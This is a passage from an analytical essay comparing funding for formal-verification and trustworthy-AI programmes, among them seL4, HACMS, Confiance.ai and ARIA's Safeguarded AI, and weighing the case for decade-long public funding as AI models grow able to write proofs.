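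France has continued to work through its public laboratories. CEA-List, which maintains Frama-C, built a neural network verifier called PyRAT that came second in VNN-COMP in 2024. A larger French programme, Confiance.ai, brought CEA and Inria together with companies such as Airbus, Renault and Thales. The state and the programme's industrial partners provided about €45 million for 2021 to 2024 to develop methods for building AI that industry could trust. The EU put about €12 million into TAILOR, a research network on trustworthy AI, from 2020. Confiance.ai and TAILOR both covered much more than formal verification.

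Two private donors, Renaissance Philanthropy and the trading firm XTX Markets, set up the AI for Math Fund in late 2024. Its first grants, in 2025, totalled $18 million for 29 projects, many of which produce tools and data for proof assistants. The tools are for mathematics in general, but people who verify software also use some of them.

### Amounts and durations

The table compares these programmes with the earlier cases for which a rough total exists. The annual sums are in millions of 2026 US dollars.

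| Programme | Total | Years | Annual sum | People | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompCert's first proof | €0.4m (assumed) | 2005–2011 | 0.1 | Less than one full-time, on average | Verified compiler |
| seL4's first proof | $6m | 2005–2009 | 2 | About five full-time | Verified kernel |
| DEPLOY | €12.4m | 2008–2012 | 6 | 15 partners | ProB in railway use, little use of Event-B |
| HACMS | $103m | 2012–2017 | 24 | Unknown | Two aircraft that withstood the red team |
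| DeepSpec | $10m | 2016–2021 | 3 | Four universities | Partly connected proofs, textbooks |
| Confiance.ai | €45m | 2021–2024 | 14 | Companies and public laboratories | Methods for industrial AI |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | $20m | Awards over two years from 2023 | 11 | University teams | Research |
| Safeguarded AI | £59m | 2024–2027 | 22 | At least 45 projects | Unfinished |
| Safeguarded AI's eight security projects | £22m | 2026–2027 | 23 | Planned teams of 2 to 4 | Unfinished |
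| AI for Math Fund, first grants | $18m | About two years from 2025 | 9 | 29 projects | Unfinished |

The conversions use approximate exchange rates for each period ($1.30 to the pound for ARIA) and US consumer prices, with 3% inflation assumed for 2026. The security projects are part of the £59 million, so adding the two rows would count them twice. DEPLOY's figure covers only the EU grant. The CompCert figure is the earlier estimate, which leaves out Rocq and is based on four person-years of work, while ARIA puts the effort at six. The HACMS total includes a planned figure for 2015.

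This comparison omits some important cases. No complete costs have been published for the software on Paris line 14 or the other French tools, and DARPA's spending on Assured Autonomy would have to be pieced together from yearly budget books.

With those gaps in mind, ARIA's programme spends nearly as much a year as HACMS did, and about ten times as much as the first seL4 proof. But it spreads the money over at least 45 projects, while HACMS concentrated on four vehicles. HACMS also started with a proved kernel and compiler, whereas ARIA is trying to develop its theory, build its platform and demonstrate useful proofs in three and a half years, less time than the seL4 team took to verify one kernel.

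The two cheapest projects in the table produced the most widely cited results, but this doesn't show that small budgets work better, because the table leaves out cheap projects that failed.

### What AI companies spend

Private investment is much larger. The verification and mathematics start-ups described earlier raised about $437 million, nearly six times the whole budget of Safeguarded AI. Alphabet, Google's parent company, spent about $91 billion on capital investment in 2025, mostly for data centres and servers, which means it spent about as much every two hours as ARIA spends on Safeguarded AI in a year.

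Most of that spending is unrelated to proof, so the comparison doesn't show that companies neglect verification. But given the gap in spending, ARIA was right to leave model training to them. An £18 million organisation could not have matched their models for long, and any team with a computing budget can now rent those models. Anthropic proved its properties of 123 libraries with a general-purpose model, not one trained only to write proofs.

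Cheap access to good models means the same public money buys more AI-assisted verification. It helps less with verifying AI systems themselves, because better models write better proofs but are also larger and harder to specify.

### Should public funding still last a decade?

ARIA's experience is the best recent argument against long plans. Its machine-learning phase was meant to run for two years and was out of date before it began. A ten-year plan made in 2016 would have budgeted for people to write nearly all the proofs by hand. By 2025, general-purpose models could write some programs together with their proofs from specifications alone. In a benchmark cited by ARIA, they succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus, a verifier for Rust programs, and 27% in Lean. The tasks differed between languages, so the rates can't be used to rank the tools, and a year later they are probably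 too low.

ARIA responded by dropping the part that duplicated the companies' work and moving the money to theory and tools, without spending less on long-term foundations. It could do this because it had not yet signed the £18 million grant. This supports keeping funds uncommitted and plans flexible, which a ten-year institute can do at least as well as a three-year programme. NICTA, for example, supported the seL4 team for years without fixing every step in advance.

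The tooling may have the same problem, because a platform finished in late 2027 could already be obsolete if AI agents can soon write their own provers and databases. Tools will also need less public money if AI makes them cheaper to build, as Donaldson expects.

The case for patience is stronger for specifications and semantics, the exact definitions of what programs and processors do. ARIA points out that the official description of a processor is typically hundreds of pages of prose, and that people discover its ambiguities when two implementations behave differently. Researchers are still working out how to describe what happens when several processors share memory. AI can quickly draft a formal version of a processor's description, but someone then has to compare it with real chips, settle the ambiguities with the manufacturers, and repeat the work when the design changes.

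Companies will evidently pay to write the definitions they need. Fonseca's *Full-stack verification is the new trend* describes a start-up, SF-Tensor, that is formalising PTX, the low-level language for Nvidia's graphics chips, in Lean. Anthropic and Google also needed processor models for their own proofs. But companies have less reason to agree on a shared definition, or to maintain it for competitors after their own project ends. Without a shared definition, proofs from different companies may not fit together, which is the problem DeepSpec set out to solve.

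The case for public funding of AI verification is strong, although there is little reason to expect results. A company that writes the specification for its own model has an interest in choosing one the model can meet, and no company can decide for everyone which risks are acceptable. Yet ten years of funding might not produce a usable specification of good behaviour for a general-purpose model, partly because people disagree about what good behaviour is. Physical-system controllers and software that contains AI agents are better targets for long-term funding, since engineers can already state many of the properties they want.

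Maintenance needs steady funding under either view of AI's speed. Even if AI does most of the repairs, someone must pay for the computing and decide what to specify after each change. Ammann lists the toolkit's maintenance, documentation and governance among the programme's open questions. She also leaves open whether ARIA will hold another call for applications in 2027, and names no funder for later years.
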